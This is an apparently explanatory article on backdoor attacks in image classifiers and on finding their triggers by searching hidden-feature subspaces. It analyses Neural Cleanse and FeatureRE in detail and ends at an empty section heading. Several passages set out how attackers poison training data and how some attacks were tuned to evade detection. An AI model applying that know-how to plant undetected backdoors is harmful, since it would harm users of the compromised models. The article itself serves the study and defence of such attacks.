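# Finding backdoor triggers in image classifiers through subspaces of hidden features

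## Backdoors, triggers and hidden features

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that makes it give certain inputs a label chosen by an attacker. The classifier works about as well on ordinary images as one trained without a backdoor. When an image has the trigger, which may be a small pattern or a change to the whole picture, the classifier outputs the attacker's label whatever the picture shows. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol appears on or near the face. Many security papers use "Trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor".

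Let $M$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean image with correct label $y$, $T$ the transformation that puts the trigger into an image, and $y_t$ the target label. The attacker wants

$$M(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad M(T(x)) = y_t$$

for practically every $x$. This is different from an adversarial example, a small change, usually worked out for one image, that fools a network nobody has tampered with. A backdoor has to get into the network first, and afterwards one trigger works on images the attacker has never seen.

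### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how users are exposed to backdoors when they pay someone else to train a network or when they download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them back into the training data. The network then learns to link the trigger to the target label during ordinary training, because the trigger predicts that label better than anything else in those images.

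Their first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong target digit. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the target label. For a later test, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

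*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later detection method, lists poisoned data, interference with training and direct changes to the network's weights as separate routes for an attacker. An attacker who supplies the finished model can use any of these, while one who can only poison data leaves the training to the victim. Cleaning the training set helps only a defender who has it, and someone who downloaded a finished network typically has just the network and a few correctly labelled images.

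Two numbers measure how well an attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Clean accuracy, also called benign accuracy (BA), is the share of inputs without a trigger that the network classifies correctly. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) gives typical values for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network without a backdoor reached 94.88% clean accuracy. A network with a backdoor triggered by slight image warping reached 94.15%, with an ASR of 99.55%. A user who checks only the accuracy on held-out clean images would see a difference of less than one percentage point and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

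### Searching for a trigger among the pixels

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model and some clean images, by optimisation. Neural Cleanse was the first method of this kind. It treats a trigger as a pixel mask $\mu$, with values between 0 and 1 that say how far each pixel gives way, and a pixel pattern $p$, which holds the colours that replace it. For each label $y_t$ it solves

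$$\min_{\mu,\,p}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M((1-\mu)\odot x + \mu\odot p),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \mu\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images $x$. Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives $y_t$ a high probability. The last term adds up the mask values, so that a large trigger costs more than a small one, and $\lambda$ sets how much. Without that term the search would succeed for any label in any network, since a pattern that covers the whole image can simply replace it.

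A backdoor makes its target label unusually easy to reach. Neural Cleanse runs the search once per label and compares the sizes of the masks. It scores each mask by its distance from the median size, in units of the typical deviation, and flags labels whose masks are abnormally small, with 2 as the threshold. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In the same experiments, however, the method flagged 23 labels without backdoors along with the real target on a network for 1,283 faces. The recovered trigger can also differ from the attacker's. In one face network, the original trigger was a square with a mask size of 3,481, while the search found a working trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image.

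The objective has lasted. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still runs it as a baseline, with an extra penalty that favours smooth masks.

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger overwrites a small area, as a sticker would. This assumption is its weak point because it doesn't fit colour filters or warps. A colour filter computes each new pixel from the old one, and a warp fills each position with neighbouring pixels from the same image, so no single $p$ gives the right values for two different photographs. Both also change most of the image, which the penalty on $\mu$ discourages.

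Neural Cleanse can still detect some of these backdoors. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found that networks trained in the usual way on warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected the resulting backdoors. They had to change the training procedure to create a backdoor that evaded detection. Neural Cleanse's search recovers the trigger the network learned, which can be simpler than the one the attacker intended.

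### Triggers whose changes depend on the image

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, gave the class of triggers that break the sticker assumption a formal definition. A backdoor attack is a feature-space attack if

$$\Delta(T(x),\,x)\ \text{is not a constant,}$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the triggered and the original image. Their own example is a generative network that gives any photograph the look of a sunset. The pixel changes differ from photograph to photograph, though a person would describe the effect in the same words each time.

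The definition doesn't specify $\Delta$, and the obvious reading, subtraction, gives odd results. For a sticker, the difference is $\mu\odot(p-x)$, which varies with $x$. A white square, for example, changes a dark corner a great deal and a white corner not at all. A faint wave added to every image would instead leave a constant difference. If $\Delta$ is subtraction, then the sticker is a feature-space trigger too, and Cheng and colleagues do count existing pixel-space attacks as instances of their category.

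*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the detection method FeatureRE, draws a more useful distinction. An input-space trigger is a static perturbation, meaning that the attacker pastes, mixes or adds the same content into every image. A feature-space trigger is a transformation whose pixel changes depend on the image it acts on. Filters and warps are clearly feature-space triggers.

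### The triggers by name

Researchers test defences on a fairly stable set of attacks, three of which use fixed content. BadNets puts a small patch in a fixed place, such as a white square in a corner or a sticker on a traffic sign. Blend faintly mixes a second image into all or part of the picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) writes this as $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $t$ is the second image and $\lambda$ its strength. SIG overlays the image with regular stripes that follow a sine wave.

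The Filter attack recolours the entire picture, like an Instagram filter. WaNet warps every image in the same slight, smooth way, without adding new content. Bpp reduces the number of colour levels. By default, it keeps 5 bits per colour channel, which gives 32 levels instead of the usual 256. To hide the banding this would cause, it uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

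These changes also vary in how visible they are, which is separate from whether they depend on the image. In *BppAttack*, Wang and colleagues showed 40 people a mixture of clean and triggered traffic signs and asked which were which. People were wrong in 5.0% of cases for patches, 4.7% for Blend, 2.2% for SIG and 30.9% for WaNet. For Bpp they were wrong in 49.4% of cases, about what guessing would give.

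Two other attacks make a separate pattern for each image. The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) (Nguyen and Tran, 2020, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*) uses a generator network to make a visible pattern from each image and overlays the pattern on that image. A pattern made for one image is meant not to work on another, and mostly doesn't. With mismatched patterns, the networks still correctly labeled 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.80% of images in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Nguyen and Tran say Neural Cleanse fails on IAD because no single small pattern activates the backdoor on all inputs.

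ISSBA, an attack by Li and colleagues, covers the image with noise too faint to see. The noise differs from image to image but always encodes the same short string, such as the name of the target label. They call triggers sample-specific when no two different images have the same trigger.

The last two names describe the labels more than the trigger's appearance. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds them all correct. Label-specific or all-to-all targeting replaces the single target label with a rule, usually that an image of class $y$ should go to class $y+1$. The more common single-target attack is called all-to-one. Under an all-to-all rule, the output depends on both the trigger and the image's original class, so the network must also recognise what the picture shows.

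### Hidden activations, and where to cut the network

A classifier computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x.$$

Training sets the weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. For the layers between the image and the output, the numbers in $a_i$ are the hidden activations, also called features in this literature. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each activation responds to a limited region of the previous layer. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The final layer turns the last hidden activations into one probability per class.

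One can cut such a network at any layer and write it as $M(x) = B(A(x))$. The feature extractor $A$ maps the image to the activations at the cut, $a = A(x)$, and the head $B$ maps those activations to the label. By default, FeatureRE cuts at the last convolutional layer. Since the head receives only $a$, a trigger can change the label only by changing $a$, whether the trigger is a sticker or a warp.

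Early results suggested that the change might be easy to locate. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that became active when the trigger was present, while the others changed little. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activations. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% to zero. Both results come from networks with fixed, visible triggers, the easiest case, and do not show that a warp or a filter affects so few neurons.

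Neural Cleanse nevertheless searches only in pixel space, and describes detecting anomalies inside a network as notoriously hard. FeatureRE instead searches $a$ for a backdoor subspace, a set of activations that share fixed values on a few selected features. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, activations lack the known range and visible meaning that help constrain a search over pixels, so a search over activations needs other constraints.

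## What the backdoor subspace is

Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor subspace with two vectors, each as long as the list of activations at the cut. The feature mask $m$ has a 1 for every selected feature and a 0 for every other feature. The feature pattern $t$ holds the values that the selected features take when the trigger is present. The subspace is the set

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot t\},$$

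which they call the Trojan hyperplane. For a single feature $i$, the equation is $m_i a_i = m_i t_i$. If $m_i = 0$, both sides are zero and $a_i$ can be anything. If $m_i = 1$, then $a_i$ must equal $t_i$.

The formula $(1-m)\odot a + m\odot t$ moves any activation vector $a$ into $H$ by overwriting the selected features and leaving the others unchanged. This is Neural Cleanse's stamping step, applied to activations instead of pixels. The stamped vector is the point of $H$ closest to $a$.

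Every choice of $m$ and $t$ gives such a set in every network, so the formula alone isn't a claim about backdoors. FeatureRE's assumption adds two conditions. The landing condition is that triggered images land in $H$, meaning $A(T(x)) \in H$ for practically every $x$. The label condition is that stamping the pattern onto a clean image's activations makes the head output the target label, whatever the other features are. A backdoor can meet the label condition but not the landing condition, as a small example below shows.

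Wang and colleagues also describe the backdoor features as orthogonal to the rest. In $H$, the selected axes are orthogonal to the free ones for any mask, because they are all coordinate axes. Calling the features orthogonal is therefore an empirical claim only insofar as it refers to the label condition.

### How many features it fixes

Suppose the cut has $n$ features and the mask selects $k$ of them. Each selected feature removes one degree of freedom, so $H$ has $n-k$ dimensions, or codimension $k$. It is an affine subspace, meaning that it is flat but need not pass through the origin. It is also axis-aligned, because changing any single unselected feature keeps a point within $H$. With three features, $H$ is a plane for $k=1$, a line for $k=2$ and a point for $k=3$. A hyperplane is a flat set with exactly one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the name "Trojan hyperplane" is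 accurate only for $k=1$.

In practice $k$ is in the hundreds. The code for *FeatureRE* (2022), from the Rutgers University group RUSSS, splits ResNet18 after its last convolutional block. For a CIFAR-10 image, that block produces 512 channels, each a 4×4 grid, which makes 8,192 features. The paper's default limit on the mask is 5% of the features. At that limit, $H$ fixes about 410 coordinates and leaves about 7,780 free.

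The head that follows averages each channel over its 16 positions and applies one linear layer, which turns the 512 averages into one score (logit) per class. The head therefore cannot distinguish between positions within a channel. A mask of 410 features could cover almost 26 complete channels, or a single position in each of 410 channels, leaving the other 15 positions in each channel to vary from image to image.

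### What a soft mask does to the definition

This count depends on a mask of zeros and ones. A search by gradient descent needs a mask that can change gradually, so the code computes each entry as

$$m_i = \frac{\tanh(\theta_i)}{2+\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-7},$$

where $\theta_i$ can be any real number. The formula keeps every entry strictly between 0 and 1. If one then applies the definition of $H$ literally, it collapses. When every $m_i$ is positive, the equation $m_i a_i = m_i t_i$ forces $a_i = t_i$ for all 8,192 features, and $H$ is the single point $t$.

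Limiting the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its entries, limits the total amount of replacement but not the number of features involved. A mask with 410 ones and zeros elsewhere has size 410, and stamping with it replaces 410 features completely. A mask with 0.05 in all 8,192 places has size 409.6, and stamping with it moves every feature 5% of the way towards $t$, much as Blend does with pixels. Someone who wanted to count the features could round the mask afterwards, but would then have to check that the rounded mask still produces the target label.

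### The relaxed version

Hidden activations never match exactly across real images, so Wang and colleagues require only that triggered images lie in a relaxation $H^*$ of the subspace with high probability. They take $t$ to be the average of the selected features over triggered images and limit the standard deviation of those features, by default to 0.25, rather than writing $H^*$ out as a set.

A standard deviation belongs to a collection of images, so it can't settle whether one particular activation vector is in $H^*$. A set that fits the idea would be

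$$H_\delta = \{a : \lVert m\odot(a-t)\rVert \le \delta\}.$$

With a mask of zeros and ones, the norm is the distance from $a$ to $H$, and $H_\delta$ equals $H$ when $\delta = 0$. If 410 selected features each have a standard deviation of at most 0.25, the root-mean-square distance of triggered images from $H$ is at most $0.25\sqrt{410}$, or about 5.1. Unlike $H$, $H_\delta$ has the full 8,192 dimensions, because it confines the selected features to a neighbourhood of $t$ without fixing any of them.

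The paper describes a limit on the standard deviation at each selected position, but the code is more permissive and limits only the mask-weighted average across features. With an average limit of 0.25, the deviations of 410 fully selected features can add up to 102.5, and in principle one feature could account for all of it while the rest stayed constant. The code also defaults to a limit of 1 instead of 0.25 and a mask size of 3% instead of 5%, though a user can change both.

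### The plots behind the definition

Wang and colleagues give a set of plots as evidence for the definition. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, which they call BadNets, Clean Label, SIG, Filter, WaNet and Input-aware Dynamic (IAD). For each attack, they plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer as points in three dimensions.

The two horizontal axes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They ran it on clean training images. For the vertical axis, they made triggered images and ranked the neurons by their importance to the backdoor with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a network's output. They kept the top 3%, which is about 246 of 8,192 features if one counts every position separately. The height of a triggered image in the plot is

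$$z = \lVert m\odot A(T(x))\rVert,$$

where $m$ selects those top neurons. Most triggered images came out at a similar height and looked like a flat sheet. The clean images did not.

The result is most informative for WaNet and IAD. Their triggers depend on the image, so these attacks don't guarantee that a measurement inside the network will be roughly the same for every triggered image. If the triggered images had scattered over all heights, the landing condition would have been false for the neurons in question.

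Having similar heights is still a much weaker condition than the landing condition. The height is the length of a vector with about 246 entries, and very different vectors can have the same length. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ both have length 5. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, and they look like a flat sheet in the plot only because length is one of its axes. Wang and colleagues also don't quantify how similar the heights were.

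The horizontal axes are also a limitation, because they cover only two of 8,192 directions and each principal component mixes all the features, including the selected ones. So the plot does not separate the fixed features from the free ones. It does show whether triggered images still differ along the directions in which clean images differ most, as one would expect if the trigger left the rest of the picture's content in place.

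They also used the real trigger to choose the neurons, picking those that mattered most to its effect, so it would be surprising if triggered images did not stand out on them. One could probably get a similar picture from a clean network by ranking neurons by their importance to the label "cat" and plotting cats against everything else. All six plots are of backdoored networks, so there is no such comparison. A defender also can't make this plot, since it requires the trigger, and the plots don't show whether a search without the trigger would find the same neurons.

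### Constant values and constant shifts

A head small enough to work out by hand shows what the landing condition adds. Take four features that lie between 0 and 1 on clean images, and two labels with logits

$$s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 3a_4, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2.$$

The label with the larger logit wins. On a clean image with $a_4$ near 0, the winner depends on the picture.

If a trigger sets $a_4$ to 1, the target logit is at least 3 and the other is at most 2, so the classifier predicts the target label for every image with the trigger. The backdoor subspace is $\{a : a_4 = 1\}$. It is a hyperplane because it fixes one feature, and both conditions hold.

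Now suppose a different trigger adds 2.5 to $a_1$. The target logit is at least 2.5, which is still above 2, so this trigger also works on every image. But it shifts $a_1$ by a constant instead of setting it to a constant, so $a_1$ now ranges from 2.5 to 3.5. Adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation, so if $a_1$ is uniformly distributed on clean images, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, both before and after the trigger. This is above FeatureRE's limit of 0.25.

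Stamping would still flip the label. The mean of $a_1$ under this trigger is 3, and setting $a_1 = 3$ makes the target logit at least 3 for any image. The set $\{a : a_1 = 3\}$ therefore meets the label condition, although triggered images lie up to 0.5 away from it and almost none lie exactly in it. A search only for a pattern that flips the label would succeed here but would wrongly represent the backdoor as a fixed value.

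To test the label condition, the code uses each transformed image's own values for the selected features, instead of the mean $t$, and takes the remaining features from a randomly chosen clean image. The displacement trigger also passes this test, because $a_1$ never falls below 2.5. Only the method's limit on the standard deviation therefore distinguishes a constant value from a constant shift.

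The limit makes that distinction unreliably because it depends on the scale of the activations. If we halve $a_1$ and double its weight in the head, the classifier gives the same answer for every image, but the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the displacement now passes. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that scaling a network's weights leaves its output the same, which makes activation values hard to constrain.

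The plots would not show the difference either. Suppose 246 selected features all behave like $a_1$ under the second trigger, independently of one another, so that each varies by about 10% of its mean. The vector's length is then about 47 with a standard deviation of 0.29, or 0.6%, because the variations largely average out. Triggered images would appear as a very flat sheet even though no feature was constant.

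A network with no backdoor can have many subspaces that meet the label condition. In a linear head, if a feature has a larger weight for one label than for every other label, the network predicts that label whenever the feature is high enough and the other features stay within a bounded range. So $a_1$ in the example could be an ordinary feature of the target class, and finding an $H$ that meets the label condition is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. FeatureRE's search also limits the size of the mask and how far the image may change.

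### Backdoor directions

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe a backdoor by a direction in feature space. They take images that the network classifies correctly, add the real trigger to them, and compare the average features with and without it:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

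Calculating the backdoor subspace requires the trigger, so the method can't detect an unknown backdoor. It can help study a known one, and the paper uses it to look for alternative triggers.

A trigger can have a direction, which describes how images move on average, without having a subspace that describes where they end up. In the small example, $d$ points along the $a_4$ axis for the trigger that sets $a_4$ and along the $a_1$ axis for the trigger that adds to $a_1$, but only the first trigger has a subspace that its images end up in.

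Abad and colleagues tested their direction $d$ on 100 CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet18 network with a BadNets backdoor. They moved each image's clean features along $d$ and measured the movement as a percentage of the distance between that image's clean and triggered features. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 60% of the distance and nearly 100% at the full distance, and it stayed there when they continued to 150%.

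So the head responded to everything past a threshold rather than to one exact value of the features, just as the small head responds to any $a_4$ above $2/3$. This was a single attack with a fixed patch. The result is also roughly what one should expect from a linear last layer, since Abad and colleagues report that $d$ raises the target's logit more than the others. Still, it suggests that a set of exactly fixed values is at best a small part of what activates the backdoor.

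In their wider account of the geometry, they suggest that clean images outside the target class form a cloud that is thin along $d$, and that the trigger shifts this cloud without changing its shape much. The triggered images then lie close to a set $\{a : d\cdot a = c\}$, for some number $c$. This set is a hyperplane in the ordinary sense, but it generally isn't axis-aligned, because $d$ can mix thousands of features. For example, if $a_1 + a_2$ were the same for every triggered image while $a_1$ and $a_2$ each varied, the images would lie in a hyperplane, but FeatureRE's landing condition would fail for both features, and a mask over individual features could not express the constraint on their sum.

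### Separate clusters

Some defenders sort training samples by their activations, expecting clean and poisoned samples with the same label to form separate clusters. That separation depends on how large the gap between the groups is compared with the spread inside each one, while the existence of $H$ depends on whether some features have the same value throughout the triggered group.

A backdoor subspace and a gap between clean and triggered images can each occur without the other. The trigger that adds 2.5 to $a_1$ moves it from a range of 0 to 1 into a range of 2.5 to 3.5, which gives two separate clusters but no constant feature. If $a_4$ varies over the whole range from 0 to 1 on clean images, the trigger that sets it to 1 puts every triggered image on one face of the cube that the clean images fill, so there is a backdoor subspace but no gap.

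Clustering also differs in that it requires poisoned samples, which someone who downloaded a finished network doesn't have. A search for $H$ has to generate its own candidates for triggered images.

### Linear decision regions

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, a 2022 paper from the same group that introduced the training method NONE, had a similar idea about pixels. They consider a fixed trigger with pixel mask $\mu$ and pattern $p$. If it works on every image and no other trigger works, their theorem states, the network has exactly one backdoor region of the form

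$$\{x : \mathrm{diag}(\mu)\,x = \mathrm{diag}(\mu)\,p\},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\mu)$ is the matrix with the mask on its diagonal. Written out, the equation is $\mu\odot x = \mu\odot p$, which is the definition of $H$ with pixels in place of features. The same remark about dimension applies. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits fixes one coordinate and gives a real hyperplane. The 3×3 yellow patch in FeatureRE's BadNets experiments fixes 27 (nine pixels with three colour values each).

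The proof follows mostly from the definitions. The sticker overwrites exactly the pixels in the equation, so an image satisfies the equation exactly when it has the sticker. The set is flat because of how the attacker pastes the trigger, regardless of the network. So the argument doesn't apply to a warp or a filter, which fixes no pixel, and it gives no reason to expect constant values among the hidden features.

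The requirement that no other trigger works is also too strong. Enlarging the sticker by one pixel of any colour makes a different trigger, but every image that has it also has the original sticker, and so gets the target label. The theorem's two assumptions therefore contradict each other unless the trigger covers the whole image, and one has to read the second as excluding only triggers that don't contain the original. Wang and colleagues accept that real attacks don't fully meet either assumption. For real networks, they claim only that the actual backdoor region overlaps with the flat one, to a degree given by the ASR.

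A small network that sorts points in a plane into five classes gives a good picture of a relaxed subspace, because a plot can show both dimensions. The trigger sets a point's second coordinate to 0.6. At poisoning rates of 7.5%, 10% and 15%, the network gave the target label to an area around the line at height 0.6, and this area came closer to the ideal as the rate went up.

*Training with More Confidence* adds a proposed explanation for why backdoors produce flat decision regions. Most image classifiers use piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the inputs to a layer are positive, the layer acts as a linear function. In a ResNet18 network whose backdoor was confined to known neurons, Wang and colleagues found that the inputs to those neurons were mostly positive only when the trigger was present.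 They conclude that backdoors make layers more linear, and that this produces the flat regions.

$H$ doesn't depend on this explanation. A strongly non-linear head could output the target label everywhere on $H$ and a different label right next to it. At FeatureRE's default cut in ResNet18, the head is an average followed by a linear layer, so all boundaries between labels are flat in feature space whether or not the network has a backdoor.

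## Why backdoor features might be independent of the others

FeatureRE's search is useful only if real backdoors tend to have a backdoor subspace. Wang and colleagues give an argument for expecting one, which comes down to five claims:

1. The trigger produces the target label whatever the image shows.
2. The backdoor features therefore decide the output whatever values the other features take.
3. They therefore take fixed values on a small set of coordinates, which gives the subspace.
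4. Later layers separate features better than earlier ones, and backdoor features that are independent in one layer stay independent in every later layer.
5. A layer that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones lowers clean accuracy or ASR, so every successful backdoor has independent features at the last convolutional layer.

The first claim is close to the definition of a single-target backdoor, but it fails for all-to-all attacks. Anyone who has the trigger can check the claim by measuring the ASR. Neither the claim of independence nor the claim of fixed coordinates follows logically from the one before it. The claims about later layers and mixing are empirical, and Wang and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to them.

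### From a reliable trigger to independent features

The ASR is measured only on the combinations of activations that triggered images produce. Independence means that the backdoor features must also work in combinations that no image produces, such as the backdoor features of one picture together with all the other features of a clean picture. A trigger that works on every image can still fail on these combinations, because it may work partly by changing the other features.

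Take a head with the logits

$$s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 1.5\,a_4, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2,$$

where all features lie between 0 and 1 on clean images. Suppose the trigger sets $a_4$ to 1 and also halves $a_2$. The target logit is then at least 1.5 and the other at most 1, so the ASR is 100%. Now stamp only $a_4 = 1$ onto a clean image with $a_1 = 0.2$ and $a_2 = 0.9$. The target logit is 1.7 and the other is 1.8, so the head gives the other label. Adding $a_2$ to the mask would restore the target label, but $a_2$ still varies between triggered images, from 0 to 0.5.

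Real triggers could easily behave like this. A sticker hides whatever is behind it, and a filter or a warp changes the whole picture, so each can weaken the evidence for the correct label while adding evidence for the target label.

### From independent features to a few fixed coordinates

The claim that backdoor features are independent of the others is the weakest step. Wang and colleagues describe it as an intuition, without deriving it, and look to the plots of triggered images for confirmation.

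Even if the backdoor features determine the output regardless of the other features, no single backdoor feature has to take a fixed value. As the earlier examples showed, the backdoor features could determine the output through a threshold or a combination of many features.

Independence also doesn't imply that the backdoor uses few features. Suppose a trigger raises each of the 512 channel averages in ResNet18 by 0.05, and each channel's weight in the head is 0.5 higher for the target label than for any other label. The trigger then adds $512 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 12.8$ to the target's lead, which would be enough to make the classifier predict that label for almost every image. A mask limited to 5% of the channels covers about 26 of them, which contribute only 0.65 of the 12.8, so no small group of features accounts for most of the trigger's effect.

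Training may well produce more concentrated backdoors than this. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the attack still worked when the researchers kept only the 1% of neurons that the trigger changed most. But those experiments used visible patches in particular networks, and a trigger's reliability is no reason to expect every backdoor to be that concentrated.

### Do later layers keep the features separate?

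To support the claim about depth, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found features in deeper convolutional layers are more disentangled, meaning roughly that different features respond to different properties of the image. This is only a tendency, so it doesn't guarantee that features that are independent in one layer will stay independent in the next.

Suppose a trigger fixes $a_4$ at 1 while $a_1$ varies between 0 and 1. The next layer computes $b_1 = a_4 + a_1$ and $b_2 = a_4 - a_1$, then applies ReLU. On triggered images, $b_1$ ranges from 1 to 2 and $b_2$ from 0 to 1, so neither is constant, but their sum is always 2. The triggered images still lie in a flat set, but this set is no longer aligned with the feature axes, so a mask over individual features can no longer describe it.

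A network can mix backdoor and ordinary features in every coordinate without losing clean accuracy or ASR. Here, $b_1 + b_2$ is at most 1 on clean images with $a_4 = 0$, so a linear head can recognise the trigger from the sum without error.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of depth by cutting ResNet18 at five layers and running FeatureRE at each cut. They used CIFAR-10 networks with four attacks and measured how often FeatureRE correctly classified a network as backdoored or clean.

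| Attack | 9th layer | 11th | 13th | 15th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter | 88% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| WaNet | 85% | 88% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| IAD | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 86.50% | 87.75% | 89.50% | 94.00% | 94.75% |

The trend is clear but comes from few networks. The percentages are consistent with 40 networks per attack, half of them backdoored, the same number as in the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments. If the same number was used here, moving the cut from the 9th layer to the last gave about 13 more correct verdicts out of 160.

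The experiment also measures detection rather than independence, and where the network is cut affects the search in other ways. In a standard ResNet18 for images of this size, the 9th convolutional layer produces 32,768 features and the last one 8,192. Cutting at the 9th layer instead of the last also leaves eight more convolutional layers in the head. The later cut therefore gives the search fewer unknowns and a simpler head, which should make it easier even if the features are no more independent.

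### A backdoor trained to be less independent

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by trying to build a successful backdoor without independent features. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushed the backdoor features away from independence. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% on ordinary BadNets networks to 65% on these networks, where guessing would give 50%. Clean accuracy and ASR were also lower than for BadNets, at 87.36% compared with 94.34% and 93.67% compared with 99.98%, respectively.

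They take the two drops to confirm that a network without independent features has low clean accuracy or a low ASR. But a backdoor with an ASR of 93.67% still works, and the IAD networks in their own experiments on removing backdoors had a lower ASR, 92.44%. Clean accuracy fell more, though the drop looks larger against BadNets than it would against the Filter, WaNet and IAD networks in those experiments, which had between 91% and 92%. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that 87% was low.

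So the test shows that weakening independence has a drawback, not that successful backdoors must be independent. The size of the drawback is also uncertain, because the test weakened independence in only one way, and another way might have a smaller drawback. Wang and colleagues also don't report how far independence fell. The penalty may have removed most of it or only enough to make the search fail. In the second case, the remaining independence could explain why the attack still worked.

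### Learning the backdoor first

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of how backdoors and ordinary classification stay separate during training. Shiqing Ma co-wrote both this paper and the FeatureRE paper. The theory starts from the observation that networks learn the backdoor much faster than the main task. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), a BadNets network had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of 71%, which rose to 94% by epoch 100.

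Zhang and colleagues therefore treat training as two tasks, first the backdoor and then clean classification. This lets them use results from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another and may forget the earlier ones.

They tested this explanation by separating the two stages. They trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs, then on only clean images for 100. Clean accuracy reached 91% and the ASR was still 100%, so the clean training had not erased the backdoor. However, most images in a poisoned dataset are clean, so the first stage also taught the network to classify clean images. By the end of that stage, it already classified 73% of them correctly.

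#### The theorem that the backdoor persists

Let $\theta_b$ be the network's weights after the backdoor stage, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean stage, and $f(x_b,\theta)$ the output on a triggered image $x_b$. The theory approximates the output as a linear function of the weights:

$$f(x_b,\theta_c) = f(x_b,\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

This approximation is best for very wide networks whose weights move little during training. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the direction in weight space that changes the output fastest. The central assumption, gradient orthogonality, is that clean training moves the weights perpendicular to it:

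$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b) \perp (\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

The dot product is then zero, so $f(x_b,\theta_c) = f(x_b,\theta_b)$ and the backdoor is unchanged.

That is the whole proof, and the theorem does little more than restate its assumption. Within the approximation, the output on a triggered image stays the same exactly when the dot product is zero. The theorem therefore gives a condition that would preserve a backdoor, but no reason why training should satisfy it.

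A second theorem allows the directions to be only roughly perpendicular. If $r_b$ is the average squared error on triggered images after the first stage and $\tilde r_b$ is the error after the second, then

$$\tilde r_b \le 2r_b + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x_b)^2\big],$$

where $\Delta(x_b)$ is the change in output that clean training causes. Zhang and colleagues show that the last term is at most a constant times the squared overlap between the gradients on clean and triggered images. If the overlap is small, the backdoor survives. They also conclude that a large overlap weakens the backdoor, which doesn't follow, since the true error can be far below its upper bound.

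The derivation also has a gap. It inverts a matrix that is invertible only if there are at least as many training examples as weights, but the theory is meant for networks with more weights than examples. For example, ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Using the smallest change in the weights that fits the clean data fixes this and gives the same bound.

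#### Linearity

In the other half of their theory, Zhang and colleagues propose that a network with an attack success rate near 100% has a hyperplane that captures the backdoor behaviour, and that this hyperplane forms early and survives clean training. Their reasoning resembles the explanation of flat decision regions in *Training with More Confidence*. The proof relies partly on their own measurements, so the proposal is better read as a hypothesis with some evidence.

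### How the two properties score across attacks

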